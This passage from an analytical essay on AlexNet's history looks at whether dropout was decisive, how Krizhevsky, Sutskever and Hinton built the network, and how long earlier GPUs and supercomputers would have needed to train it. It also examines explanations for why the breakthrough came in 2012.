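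An entry with all of AlexNet's methods except dropout would therefore have finished between three points behind Xerox and two points ahead. AlexNet, as a single network with dropout, was 8.2 points ahead of Xerox. Vision researchers could easily have ignored a narrow win by a method that few of them knew how to use, since Xerox had just improved its own result by more than that margin in one year.

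One comparison isn't enough to show how necessary dropout was. Hinton's group tried many designs and kept the one that did best with dropout. A team without dropout would have looked for the design that did best without it, and might have done better than 48.6%. It could have kept only one fully connected layer and made it narrower, or altered the training pictures more strongly, as Cireşan's group did on CIFAR-10. The published figures also seem to come from a single training run of each network.

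A small result from Mishkin and colleagues supports this. They tested a network with stochastic pooling, which passes on a randomly chosen value from each block instead of the highest. Adding dropout raised the share of correct first guesses only from 42.9% to 43.8%. Dropout had less overfitting to prevent because stochastic pooling also adds randomness and the network's fully connected layers were half as wide as AlexNet's. Dropout's large effect in 2012 was partly due to the size of AlexNet's fully connected layers.

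### Whether dropout could have come earlier

Dropout needs no special hardware. A programmer can add it to a working network in a few lines, and the argument for averaging models, which dropout approximates, was already well known. Hinton's group first tried it on MNIST, which had been available since the 1990s. The best published result on MNIST for an ordinary network, trained without pre-training or distorted copies of the digits, was 160 errors. Dropout in the hidden layers reduced this to about 130, and also dropping a fifth of the pixels reduced it to about 110.

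The dropout experiment made 3,000 passes through the digits. In 2005, Steinkraus and colleagues tested Intel's matrix library on a Pentium 4. That setup would have taken about 5 minutes per pass for a network with 794,000 weights. The smallest dropout network had about 1.3 million weights, so at the same speed per weight, the 3,000 passes would have taken two and a half weeks. Someone with an office computer could have discovered dropout in 2005, but each attempt would have been slow enough to discourage a person who was only guessing.

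Researchers also had less reason to look for dropout then. It helps most when a network has far more weights than its examples can determine, and people rarely trained such networks on slow machines. They chose smaller networks, which overfitted less and finished training sooner. Graphics cards made oversized networks practical, so overfitting became a more common problem. Affordable computing probably brought the discovery of dropout forward, even though the method did not require it.

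### What later networks kept

Later work suggests that several of AlexNet's methods were optional, so earlier researchers might not have needed luck to find a combination that worked.

Response normalisation was the first of AlexNet's methods to be dropped. *neon alexnet implementation* (nervanazoo, 2016), a version of the network for the neon software library, leaves it out, as does the version Mishkin and colleagues used for their tests. VGGNet, a deeper network from 2014, returned to non-overlapping pooling blocks. Mishkin and colleagues found such blocks slightly better than AlexNet's overlapping ones, with 48.4% of first guesses right compared with 47.1%. The difference is probably because their non-overlapping blocks also left larger maps for the next layers. AlexNet's makers, by contrast, had compared versions with maps of equal size.

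GoogLeNet and ResNet, which won the contest in 2014 and 2015, had no large fully connected layers. They average each final feature map to one number and connect these numbers to the output. This removes most of the weights that made dropout valuable in AlexNet. Batch normalisation further reduced the need for dropout, and its inventors used less dropout in networks that included it.

Max-pooling had a larger effect than the overlap between its blocks. In tests by Mishkin and colleagues, replacing max-pooling with averaging, as in LeCun's early digit network, lowered accuracy by 3.6 points.

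Updating the weights after every image, as Cireşan's group did, slowed training but would not have hurt accuracy. Mishkin and colleagues got 47.4% accuracy with single images and 47.0% with batches of 256 when they adjusted the learning rate to match the batch size.

AlexNet's training settings stayed in use longer than its architecture. Four years later, Mishkin and colleagues still used a momentum of 0.9, a weight decay of 0.0005 and a starting learning rate of 0.01. They say that researchers worked largely by trial and error and by copying established networks, so the continued use of these values doesn't show that they were the best. Lowering the learning rate steadily instead of in steps added 2.2 points of accuracy. Together, the improvements that needed no extra computing raised the accuracy of their full-size version from 56.5% to 61.3%. AlexNet won by a wide margin without this gain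 of nearly five points, which suggests that a somewhat worse recipe could also have won.

### How the three came to the contest

Sutskever wanted to train a large network on many labelled pictures before anyone had shown that it would work. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he explains that a neuron can fire only about ten times in the tenth of a second a person needs to recognise an object, so ten layers should be enough for a network to do the same. He gave a similar argument to O'Reilly and said he had seen it in a paper from the early 1980s. The argument makes success plausible but doesn't show how to find the weights.

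A result from his own university convinced Sutskever that training deep networks was possible. In *Deep learning via Hessian-free optimization* (2010), Martens trained deep networks without pre-training and got better results than Hinton's laboratory had reported in 2006 on the same tasks. His method uses information about how the slope of the error changes, as well as the slope itself. The AlexNet team did not adopt this method and went back to plain backpropagation with momentum.

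Sutskever still doubted that he could get enough computing power until Krizhevsky wrote code for convolutional networks that Sutskever calls "insanely fast". Krizhevsky had been working towards it for some time. An early program, still on his web page, has a single convolutional layer and was made for graphics cards like the GTX 280 and the small pictures in CIFAR-10. It ran about 140 times as fast as a C program on a CPU, though he says the gap would probably shrink if Intel wrote a tuned convolution routine. His next version, for GTX 400 and 500 cards, made convolution several times faster again.

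Krizhevsky set up the public project for that version, *cuda-convnet*, on 29 June 2011. It could train a network on CIFAR-10 to an error of 26% in 80 seconds and to 18% in 20 minutes, without altering the pictures. The 18% error was lower than the 19.51% that Cireşan's group had reported that January. At 80 seconds a run, he could have tried a thousand variations in a day, whereas a run on ImageNet took most of a week. The team tested ReLU and response normalisation on CIFAR-10 as well as using them on ImageNet, so part of the search for good settings took very little computing time.

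According to Quartz's *The inside story of how AI got good enough*, Sutskever learned about ImageNet in 2011 and realised that Krizhevsky's code could handle it, which he says was "highly non-obvious" at the time. Hinton resisted at first, because he wanted networks that learned without labels. He later credited his students, telling Hsu, "Ilya thought we should do it, Alex made it work". The preference for unsupervised learning may therefore have delayed the work somewhat even in the laboratory that built AlexNet, although two students who disagreed with it went ahead anyway.

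### A year of trial and error

Krizhevsky took six months to match the best existing results on ImageNet and another six to reach those of the contest entry, according to Quartz. He had to extend his software, *cuda-convnet*, as he went. Hsu writes that Krizhevsky added support for several graphics cards, and the change log lists response normalisation as added on 13 March 2012. On 17 July he fixed an error that produced wrong gradients near the edges of images in another kind of normalisation.

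The program also had to supply pictures fast enough for training. Krizhevsky kept them compressed on disk, where they took up 27 gigabytes. This avoided the memory limit that Uetz and Behnke had met in 2009. According to the slides, while the cards trained on one batch, the computer copied the next to them, cropped and recoloured a third, and loaded a fourth, so altering the pictures added no training time.

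The network changed considerably between its published versions. The one described in July ran on a single card and had a complicated design. Many of its filters took input from a random selection of maps in the layer below, and its second layer also received a shrunken copy of the original picture. Hinton and colleagues admitted that they had needed this complexity to get the best results. The final AlexNet has neither feature. The abstract of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* on the conference website gives a top-1 error of 39.7% for a network with 500,000 units, apparently from an intermediate stage. The paper itself gives 37.5% and 650,000 units. The error fell by 4.9 points between the July network and the final one, nearly as much as the earlier reduction from dropout and its extra layers.

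When Hsu asked to publish the code in 2020, he found that many versions existed. Google, which had acquired the researchers' company, had to help identify the 2012 version, and the release took five years to arrange. Computer History Museum's *CHM Makes AlexNet Source Code Available to the Public* (2025) announced the release that March. Krizhevsky had shared his single-card program from the start, but support for training on several cards became public only in July 2014. Other laboratories could therefore learn from his convolution code almost at once, but had to write the two-card part themselves.

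The dropout figures fit the team's progress over the two halves of that year well. A network without dropout came within a few points of the best existing methods, which is roughly where the team stood after six months, according to Quartz. If the team added dropout in the second half, as its publication in July suggests, it helped turn a near tie into a clear lead. Entries for the previous contest were due in October 2011, when Krizhevsky's public code was less than four months old. At the pace he kept, he would not yet have caught up with Xerox.

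## Which earlier computers could have trained AlexNet

A researcher who had AlexNet's recipe in 1997 or 2005 would still have needed a computer that could finish the training in a reasonable time. The sizes of the network's layers determine how much arithmetic one training run takes, and dividing that amount by a computer's speed gives its training time.

### The arithmetic in one training run

AlexNet does about 725 million multiplications to classify one picture. Each comes with an addition, so a forward pass takes 1.45 billion FLOP. Training takes about three times as much per picture, as Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, because the backward pass does the work of the forward pass twice. It does it once to send the errors to the layer below and once to find how each weight should change. (The first layer has no layer below it, which saves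 about 5%.) The total is

725 million × 2 × 3 × 1.2 million pictures × 90 passes ≈ 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* gives the same total and checks it against the training time. Two GTX 580 cards, each with a theoretical speed of 1.58 trillion FLOP/s, could have done at most 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in five and a half days. OpenAI assumed from experience that programs use about 33% of a card's theoretical speed, which gives 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Based on the direct count, the cards actually used 31%, or about 490 billion FLOP/s each on average.

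### Measured speeds from 2005 to 2011

Early programs often ran far below a card's advertised speed, so speeds that researchers measured are a better guide to what they could have done. For networks trained with backpropagation, the conversion uses the same six FLOP per weight and example. The restricted Boltzmann machines that Raina, Madhavan and Ng trained at Stanford in 2009 need ten. Their method passes values between the two layers three times and multiplies the states of connected units twice, at two FLOP per weight each time. The largest machine had 45.1 million weights, and a million examples took 1,726 seconds, so the card ran at

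45.1 million × 1 million × 10 ÷ 1,726 ≈ 260 billion FLOP/s.

The table uses the speeds of several programs to calculate how long each would have taken to perform AlexNet's 4.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP on one processor or card. The last row is for the two cards AlexNet used.

| Hardware and program | Billion FLOP/s | Time to train AlexNet |
|---|---|---|
| Pentium 4 with Intel's library, 2005 | 0.9 | 16 years |
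| GeForce 6800 Ultra, one digit at a time, 2005 | 1.4 | 11 years |
| GTX 280, fully connected, batches of 192, 2009 | 260 | 3 weeks |
| GTX 280, separate weights for each patch, batches of 192, 2009 | 83 | 9 weeks |
| GTX 280, fully connected, one digit at a time, 2010 | 30 | 6 months |
| GTX 480 or 580, convolutional, one picture at a time, 2011 | 77 | 10 weeks |
| Two GTX 580, AlexNet, 2012 | 990 | 5½ days |

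Three of these rows are for the same model of card, the GTX 280, but their times range from three weeks to six months. The longest time is for Cireşan's digit program, which changed up to 5 billion weights per second, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*.

Most of the difference between 30 and 260 billion FLOP/s comes from mini-batches. A program that changes the weights after every digit has to read each weight from the card's main memory three times, for the forward pass, the backward pass and the update, and then write it back. That moves 16 bytes for every six FLOP. Raina and colleagues put the speed of this memory at 100 gigabytes per second if threads read neighbouring numbers. At that speed the card could handle at most 6.25 billion weights per second, or about 38 billion FLOP/s. Cireşan's program was already near this limit, so further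 tuning would have achieved little. Batches of 192 largely avoid this limit.

Six months is too high an estimate for AlexNet, though. A convolutional layer uses each weight at hundreds or thousands of positions in every picture, so the memory limit would mainly have slowed the fully connected layers. Updating their 59 million weights after each of 108 million picture presentations, at 5 billion updates per second, would have taken about two weeks.

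A group with a GTX 280 and the convolution code of the time would have needed about two months for one training run. The estimate of three weeks is too optimistic because it assumes 260 billion FLOP/s, which the Stanford group reached only on very large matrices. The group's network with separate weights for each patch ran at 83 billion FLOP/s on the same card, and Cireşan's convolutional program of 2011 was no faster on newer cards.

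Better code could have shortened the training time. If a programmer had used 31% of a GTX 285's theoretical speed, as Krizhevsky did on his cards, one run would have taken about two and a half weeks. But the older cards had no automatic cache, so matching his efficiency would have been harder.

The table also helps separate gains in speed due to hardware from those due to method. Like Cireşan's program, the 2005 program by Steinkraus and colleagues changed its weights after every digit. Speed rose 21-fold between the two, from 1.4 to 30 billion FLOP/s, mostly because of better cards and easier programming. The further ninefold rise to 260 billion came from using batches on the same card. If batches had helped as much in 2005, a GeForce 6800 Ultra could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in about 15 months. Convolution runs more slowly, which would raise that to nearly four years, so a single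 card of 2005 was too slow for AlexNet even with good code.

### Whether the network would have fitted in memory

However fast a card is, it also needs enough memory to hold the network. Training stores three numbers for each of AlexNet's 60 million weights: the weight itself, its previous change (for momentum) and its current gradient. At four bytes per number, that takes 0.72 gigabytes. The network also has about 650,000 units, each of which needs an output and an error for every picture in the batch. For 128 pictures, this adds 0.67 gigabytes. Training therefore needs at least about 1.4 gigabytes. Krizhevsky's program used about 4 across its two cards, partly because it stored extra copies for pooling and normalisation.

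The GTX 280 used at Stanford had 1 gigabyte of memory. A researcher could have reduced the batch to 32 pictures, which cuts the memory needed for units to a quarter, and halved the width of the two large fully connected layers. The network would then have had about 27 million weights and needed at least 0.5 gigabytes. The smaller layers might have reduced accuracy somewhat. Splitting the network over several cards would have avoided that, but required communication code like that which Krizhevsky had to write himself.

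The memory shortage was worse in 2005. AlexNet's weights, previous changes and rates would have filled eleven of the largest textures that programmers could count on. The computer could have kept some of these numbers in its own memory and sent them to the card as needed. At 1 gigabyte per second, sending all the weights once for each of the 844,000 batches would have taken 2.3 days in total. Transfers back from the card were much slower, but even at a tenth of the speed they would have added only about three weeks. Moving the numbers back and forth would have been awkward to program, but far less of a problem than the years of arithmetic.

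### Supercomputers in 1997 and 2002

Some government laboratories had fast enough machines much earlier. ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, was the first computer to reach a trillion FLOP/s, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, a page from the organisation that ranks the world's fastest computers. It reached 1.068 trillion FLOP/s on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a very large set of equations. At that speed, AlexNet's training would have taken

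4.7 × 10¹⁷ ÷ 1.068 × 10¹² = 440,000 seconds, or 5.1 days.

In 1997, fifteen years before AlexNet, one computer could thus in principle have trained it as fast as Krizhevsky's two gaming cards did. Mattson and Henry of Intel report a higher benchmark speed, 1.34 trillion FLOP/s, in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*. The difference is about what one would expect from the number of processors, since TOP500 lists 7,264 for the slower result and the machine was planned to have more than 9,000.

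Japan's Earth Simulator opened in March 2002 and ran at 35.86 trillion FLOP/s on the same benchmark. At that speed, it could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 3.6 hours.

Linpack overstates how fast these machines would have trained AlexNet, because it works on enormous matrices that divide neatly among thousands of processors, while AlexNet's training consists of many small steps. At its benchmark speed, ASCI Red would have finished a batch of 128 pictures in about half a second. Before starting the next batch, its 4,500 nodes (small computers with shared connections) would have had to combine their changes to 60 million weights. A single node could not have stored the whole network, because the machine's 594 gigabytes of memory came to only about 130 megabytes per node. The weights and the two other numbers kept for each would have taken up the memory of at least six nodes.

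OpenAI usually assumes that training on ordinary processors reaches 17% of their theoretical speed. The table uses this figure as a more cautious estimate. It also shows how long 60 runs would have taken, which is about as many as Krizhevsky's cards could complete in a year.

| | ASCI Red, 1997 | Earth Simulator, 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark speed, trillion FLOP/s | 1.07 | 35.9 |
| Theoretical speed, trillion FLOP/s | 1.45 | 41.0 |
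| One run at benchmark speed | 5.1 days | 3.6 hours |
| One run at 17% of theoretical speed | 22 days | 19 hours |
| 60 runs at 17% of theoretical speed | 3.6 years | 47 days |

Even 17% may be too high for ASCI Red. OpenAI notes that before 2016 researchers got diminishing returns from dividing pictures among many processors, and that methods such as very large batches later raised the limit. Someone in 1997 would have needed to know those methods as well as AlexNet's recipe. It would have been simpler to train many networks at the same time, each on its own group of nodes, such as sixty networks on 75 nodes each. This would not have shortened the total time, but training each network would have required coordinating far fewer nodes.

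Almost no one could have afforded either machine. The ASCI Red contract was worth $55 million, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer*, although Route Fifty's *DOE picks Intel to Build teraflops machine* (1995) reported $46 million when the agreement was announced. The Earth Simulator project cost 60 billion yen, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004*, or about $460 million at 130 yen to the dollar.

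If a laboratory had spread the purchase price over five years of continuous use, a 22-day run on ASCI Red would have cost about $660,000 and a 19-hour run on the Earth Simulator about $200,000. Sixty runs would have cost roughly $40 million on ASCI Red and $12 million on the Earth Simulator. Krizhevsky's graphics cards cost a few hundred dollars each. The Earth Simulator also drew 3,200 kilowatts, according to TOP500, so electricity would have been a noticeable expense.

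The US Department of Energy bought ASCI Red to simulate nuclear weapons, and Japanese research agencies built the Earth Simulator to model the climate. A researcher who could prove in 2002 that one night on the Earth Simulator would transform computer vision might have been given the night, but one who only hoped it would, and who needed weeks of machine time to find good settings, would have had a much weaker case. Neither researcher could have trained AlexNet anyway, because nobody yet had a million labelled photographs.

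### Time for sixty runs

The graphics cards of 2009 also look less adequate when all the runs are counted. At nine weeks per run, 60 runs on one GTX 280 would have taken almost eleven years. But the Bonn laboratory had sixteen GPUs, and if each had trained its own network at that speed, the laboratory could have completed 60 runs in about nine months.

This would have been less useful than Krizhevsky's year, because he could look at one result before choosing the next experiment. The Bonn group would have run its experiments in four rounds of sixteen networks, with nine weeks between rounds. If an early choice such as the size of the initial weights had been wrong, all sixteen networks in a round might have failed for the same reason.

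Careful researchers would have used the full network sparingly. They could have tested most ideas on CIFAR-10, as the Toronto team did with ReLU, or on smaller versions of the ImageNet pictures. Reducing a picture from 224 to 128 pixels on each side removes about two-thirds of the work in the convolutional layers. They could also have stopped bad runs after a few passes through the training data. A good team would therefore probably have needed fewer than sixty full runs, though it would first have had to learn which results carry over from small tests to the full network.

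A team without AlexNet's recipe would also have trained more slowly. If tanh units had made training six times slower, as they did in Krizhevsky's small test, a nine-week run on a GTX 280 would have taken 13 months.

### How much less computing later methods need

After 2012, researchers found ways to reach AlexNet's accuracy with less computation. If these methods would have worked on older machines, hardware was good enough to reach that accuracy earlier than AlexNet's computing needs suggest, but only someone with knowledge from well after 2012 could have done it.

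In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained their own copy of AlexNet, which put the correct label among its first five guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. They then trained newer networks and counted the FLOP each needed to match that accuracy. By 2019 the FLOP needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. The table lists each network that set a new efficiency record. The number of passes follows from the factors Hernandez and Brown report.

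| Network | Passes through ImageNet | Cost per pass (AlexNet = 1) | Total saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 90 | 1 | |
| GoogLeNet, 2014 | 8 | 2.6 | 4.3-fold |
| MobileNet, 2017 | 11 | 0.74 | 11-fold |
| ShuffleNet, 2017 | 24 | 0.18 | 21-fold |
| ShuffleNet v2, 2018 | 20 | 0.18 | 25-fold |
| EfficientNet-b0, 2019 | 4 | 0.5 | 44-fold |

GoogLeNet used more computation per image than AlexNet but trained on far fewer images, counting repeats. ShuffleNet reduced total training computation mainly by using less per image. Hernandez and Brown attribute the overall gain to several ideas, including batch normalisation and residual connections, which let values skip past a layer, but they did not test each idea separately.

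The 44-fold gain depends on choices in the comparison. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its makers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. The learning rate mattered even more. The usual schedule cuts the rate tenfold every 30 passes, and many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Lowering the rate smoothly often made them two to four times as efficient. Hernandez and Brown did not make this change for AlexNet, so some of the gain may come from a better schedule that AlexNet could have used too. On the other hand, they did little tuning of the newer networks, and their copy of AlexNet probably started from better random weights than the original.

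Dividing the earlier times by 44 gives about three months for the GeForce 6800 Ultra of 2005 to reach AlexNet's accuracy, four and a half months for a Pentium 4 with Intel's library, and a day and a half for a GTX 280 running at 83 billion FLOP/s. An accuracy of 79.1% means a top-5 error of 20.9%, low enough to have won the ImageNet contest in 2010 or 2011.

These times are too short, because fewer FLOP do not always mean proportionally less time. ShuffleNet, for example, saves work by replacing dense layers with sparser ones, in which each unit takes input from only some of the maps. The card then does less arithmetic for each number it reads, and reading was already the bottleneck for many early programs. GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold saving is a safer guide to the possible speedup on an older card, because its layers are more conventional. It would have reduced the 2005 card's eleven years to two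 and a half.

Finding the newer designs also took a great deal of computing. EfficientNet came partly from an automatic search over possible networks. OpenAI estimates that one early search of this general kind, which trained 12,800 small networks, took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, or about 4,000 times as much as training AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown count only the final training run, not the computing used to find the design.

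Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the rate of progress differently, by fitting a formula to the published results of 124 ImageNet models. In their formula, accuracy depends on computing and the number of training pictures, and better methods can make each more effective from year to year. One year of better methods raised the formula's computing term by 0.159, while multiplying the computing by e (about 2.7) raised it by 0.154. A year of better methods therefore had about the same effect as a 2.8-fold increase in computing. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the average rate of progress was slightly slower, with the required computing halving every nine months.

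If the computing needed halved every nine months, it would fall 650-fold over seven years, many times the 44-fold saving that Hernandez and Brown measured. But the 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from 4 to 25 months, so the seven-year saving could be anywhere from tenfold to two-million-fold. Much of the difference between the two estimates also comes from the choice of target accuracy. Early networks could reach an easy target with a little more computing, but might never have reached a hard one. The 44-fold figure is more useful for estimating when someone could have matched AlexNet, because Hernandez and Brown measured it at AlexNet's accuracy.

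Erdil and Besiroglu found no statistically significant reduction in the number of pictures needed, and attributed four to eleven times as much of the improvement to better use of computing as to better use of data. With the methods of 2019, someone in 2005 could have used a slower computer, but would probably still have needed a collection about as large as ImageNet.

More recent work is mostly about language models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month estimate for images and gives a similar one, 8.4 months, for language models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives efficiency gains of two- to sixfold per year for language models, which corresponds to halving every 5 to 12 months.

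In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues question whether any single rate can describe this progress. They compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older type of language network. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at an easy target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one, which took more computing. They also found that improvements overlap. One set of changes would have brought a 21.7-fold gain if their separate effects had multiplied, but the combined gain was only 7.9-fold. If vision networks behave similarly, a method that saves a lot of computing on a large modern machine might have saved little on a workstation.

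### LeCun's 1989 network with later methods

Karpathy's 2022 reconstruction of LeCun's zip-code network tests this on a small scale. The network has 9,760 weights and does about 64,000 multiplications per digit. LeCun's team trained it on 7,291 digits, and it misclassified 102 of the test digits. Karpathy added later methods to his copy one after another.

| Change | Passes | Test digits misread |
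|---|---|---|
| Copy of the 1989 network | 23 | 82 |
| Softmax outputs, as in AlexNet | 23 | 87 |
| A newer rule for changing the weights, with weight decay | 23 | 72 |
| Digits shifted by up to one pixel | 60 | 43 |
| Dropout and ReLU | 80 | 32 |
| 1989 methods with 50,000 training digits | 100 | 54 |
| All the later methods with 50,000 training digits | | 24 |

Better methods helped more than extra training digits and took much less computing. Shifting the digits brought the largest single improvement, and LeCun's group could have done that in 1989 without any new theory. ReLU made little difference when Karpathy added it by itself to the original network, perhaps because the network was too small and shallow for tanh to hold it back. It later mattered a great deal on ImageNet.

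After these changes, Karpathy found few further improvements. Batch normalisation and residual connections help mainly in much larger networks. A tiny image transformer that he tried, with about the same amount of arithmetic, did worse than the convolutional network. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as a sign that some newer designs help only when a lot of computing is available. Karpathy concluded that if he had travelled back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer.

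How much bigger follows from the operation counts. Training the 1989 network took

64,000 × 6 × 168,000 presentations ≈ 6.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP,

so AlexNet took about 7 million times as much. LeCun's Sun workstation finished in three days, an average of about 250,000 FLOP/s. At that speed, AlexNet would have taken 60,000 years. Even with a 44-fold saving, it would have taken more than a thousand.

### Computing that researchers could have used

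Machines became faster throughout this period, but researchers did not always use the fastest ones. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022) covers more than 120 notable systems and finds that the computing used to train them doubled about every 20 months before roughly 2010, and about every 6 months afterwards. OpenAI found a similar change around 2012, from doubling about every two years to every 3.4 months, but its analysis covered far fewer systems.

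At the older rates, training compute would have taken nine to eleven years to grow 44-fold. By this measure, a typical notable project of the early 2000s could have reached AlexNet's accuracy with the methods of 2019. The comparison is very rough because the trends mix systems of different sizes and include only the final training runs. The trends also depend on how much computing researchers chose to use, not just how much they could get. For example, ASCI Red could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in days in 1997, but nobody had a reason to use it that way.

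AlexNet also used far less computation than the hardware of 2012 allowed. Epoch AI simulated the largest possible training run on GTX 580 cards and got 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, about 200 million times as much as AlexNet's training used. The best arrangement in the simulation divides 16 million cards into 1,024 groups, each training on different examples. Each group spreads the network's layers over 32 stages, with 512 cards sharing the work of each stage.

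Epoch AI had to guess some of the inputs, including the delays between cards and how much of their speed a program could use. Its result implies that the cards would have run at about half their theoretical maximum speed, whereas Krizhevsky got 31% from only two cards. At his efficiency, the run would have taken about five months instead of three. No company could have bought 16 million of these cards for one experiment, and the software of the time could not have coordinated them.

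A much smaller increase would have been realistic. At Epoch AI's price of about $300 per card, 100 cards would have cost about $30,000, not including the computers to hold them. Yet most of the results from 2012 to 2014 in OpenAI's survey used one to eight GPUs, because few groups had the software and equipment to train on more.

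## Explanations of the timing offered since 2012

A government supercomputer could have done AlexNet's arithmetic in 1997, but nobody built the network for another fifteen years. Participants and later writers, many of whom had a stake in the answer, have explained the delay in different ways. Some of their explanations account for a delay of decades much better than one of two or three years.

### Engineers and their infrastructure

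Andrej Karpathy, who rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network, argues in *Nature of progress in Deep Learning* that computing infrastructure and software have limited the field's progress for decades. He gives most of the credit for AlexNet to thousands of engineers, because LeCun would have recognised its design and training method in 1989. These engineers made chips faster and hard drives bigger, built Google's image search and Mechanical Turk, and developed GPUs and CUDA. Karpathy describes the work of Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton as the "final assembly".

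A reader replied with a parallel from the steam engine. James Watt struggled to make his engine reliable because steam escaped between the piston and the cylinder. Wilkinson had a special technique for boring cannon and used it to make cylinders that fitted. Like the gaming card, the technique was developed for a different purpose.

Most of Karpathy's explanation is right. ImageNet depended on image search and Mechanical Turk, and the groups in Stanford, Bonn, Lugano and Toronto all used CUDA. Storage probably mattered less, because Krizhevsky's compressed pictures took up 27 gigabytes, which ordinary hard drives could already hold in 2002.

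But "final assembly" makes the last step sound easier than it was. In 2012 Google's researchers had the same labelled pictures as Krizhevsky and far more computing power, but their network was much less accurate than AlexNet.

Karpathy also finds it hard to name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years, apart from supporting the large organisations that improve shared infrastructure. That seems right for 2002. Researchers would have needed cheaper parallel chips, many more photographs online and an affordable way to label them, and any one of these would have achieved little without the others.

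A lack of infrastructure explains AlexNet's absence in 2002 much better than its absence in 2011. In January 2011, Cireşan's group in Lugano had suitable graphics cards, working code and access to the images, so a description of AlexNet's methods might have brought the result forward by a year.

### How slow the computers were and how small the datasets

In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from a course he gave in 2012, Hinton blamed the failures of the 1990s on computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. He also blamed networks that were too small and starting weights that were not chosen sensibly. He contrasted this with the popular explanation, which was that support vector machines needed less expertise, gave repeatable results and had a better theory. The 2017 prologue to *ImageNet Classification with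 Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* explains more briefly that deep networks needed "far more labeled data and hugely more computation".

LeCun's 1989 zip-code network gives a rough check on these numbers. AlexNet trained on about 165 times as many pictures, so "hundreds" is about right for data. Its training took about 7 million times as much arithmetic.

LeCun's workstation was therefore millions of times too slow, rather than thousands, to train AlexNet in a week. Hinton may have been thinking of a more modest success, or of the faster machines of the later 1990s.

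Before AlexNet, Hinton proposed using unlabelled data to overcome the shortage of labels. In the abstract of a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, he blamed scarce labels and difficult optimisation for the decline of deep networks, and offered pre-training on unlabelled data as a cure for both. In the abstract of another talk, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, he reasoned that because people recognise objects with about a trillion synapses, a competitive vision program would probably have to learn a similar number of weights, and it could do that only by learning from unlabelled examples as well.

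Believers in neural networks correctly identified what they lacked but overestimated how much of it they needed. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 17,000 times fewer than a trillion. Someone who accepted Hinton's estimate had little reason to expect a million labelled photographs to be enough.

In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, published two years before AlexNet, Cireşan and his colleagues estimated that computing power per euro had grown 100- to 1,000-fold per decade, and suggested that this might matter more than better algorithms and software. Their follow-up experiment only partly supports this, because distorting the training digits reduced error about three times as much as using a larger, deeper network did. Still, training a large network on an endless supply of distorted digits was practical only with a fast graphics card.

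Their growth rate can also show whether AlexNet's hardware followed a steady trend. At Epoch AI's price, Krizhevsky's two cards cost about $600. On that trend, the same speed would have cost $15,000 to $76,000 in 2005, or 25 to 126 times as much. But a Pentium 4 with Intel's matrix library trained networks at about 0.9 billion FLOP/s that year, so matching the 990 billion FLOP/s that AlexNet's cards achieved would have taken 1,100 of them, or $1.1 million at an assumed $1,000 each.

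Mini-batches would have made training on the Pentiums faster, perhaps several times faster, but probably not fast enough to close the gap. The price of training a neural network fell faster than the price of computing in general because researchers switched from CPUs to GPUs.

### The hardware lottery

That switch is central to the argument of *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020). A research idea wins the lottery if it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than its rivals. A good idea can also lose for lack of suitable hardware, as Charles Babbage's did. He designed a programmable computer in the 1830s but never completed it, partly because he could not get parts made precisely enough. Others rediscovered its principles a century later.

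Deep neural networks are Hooker's main example of a good idea that took a long time to succeed. Most of the algorithms existed by 1989, but researchers' computers moved data between processor and memory through a single channel, which made them poorly suited to matrix multiplication. Engineers built special machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s, but there was no consumer market to pay for new versions, and users had little shared software. Hooker calls the arrival of graphics cards a "fluke" and compares it to the phonograph, which Edison intended for recording the last words of the dying rather than music.

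The work at Microsoft in 2005 fits this account well. Steinkraus, Buck and Simard preferred graphics cards to specialized chips, and ruled out support vector machines and decision trees because they were poorly suited to the cards. The hardware had begun to influence which learning methods researchers tried to speed up.

Some details of Hooker's account fit the evidence less well. Ordinary processors could train networks with multiple layers, though Hooker writes that this "simply wasn't possible". In 2005 a gaming card was only 1.5 times as fast as an ordinary processor running good code, and in 1997 ASCI Red, with thousands of Intel processors, was fast enough for AlexNet. The obstacle was that processors cost too much for the amount of arithmetic required. Ian Buck had computer vision and AI in mind when he worked on a programming language for graphics cards at Stanford, so training networks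 on GPUs was not the "entirely unimagined use case" that Hooker describes.

Hooker illustrates the advantage of GPUs by comparing Google's 16,000 processor cores with a Stanford system that did the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs. Coates and colleagues describe three servers with four GPUs each, so the fair comparison is with twelve GPUs, which is still a striking difference in cost. But neither system came close to AlexNet's accuracy, so suitable hardware alone was not enough. Hooker also says Cireşan's 2011 network improved performance on ImageNet, but his group had tested it on digits, toys and small photographs, not ImageNet.

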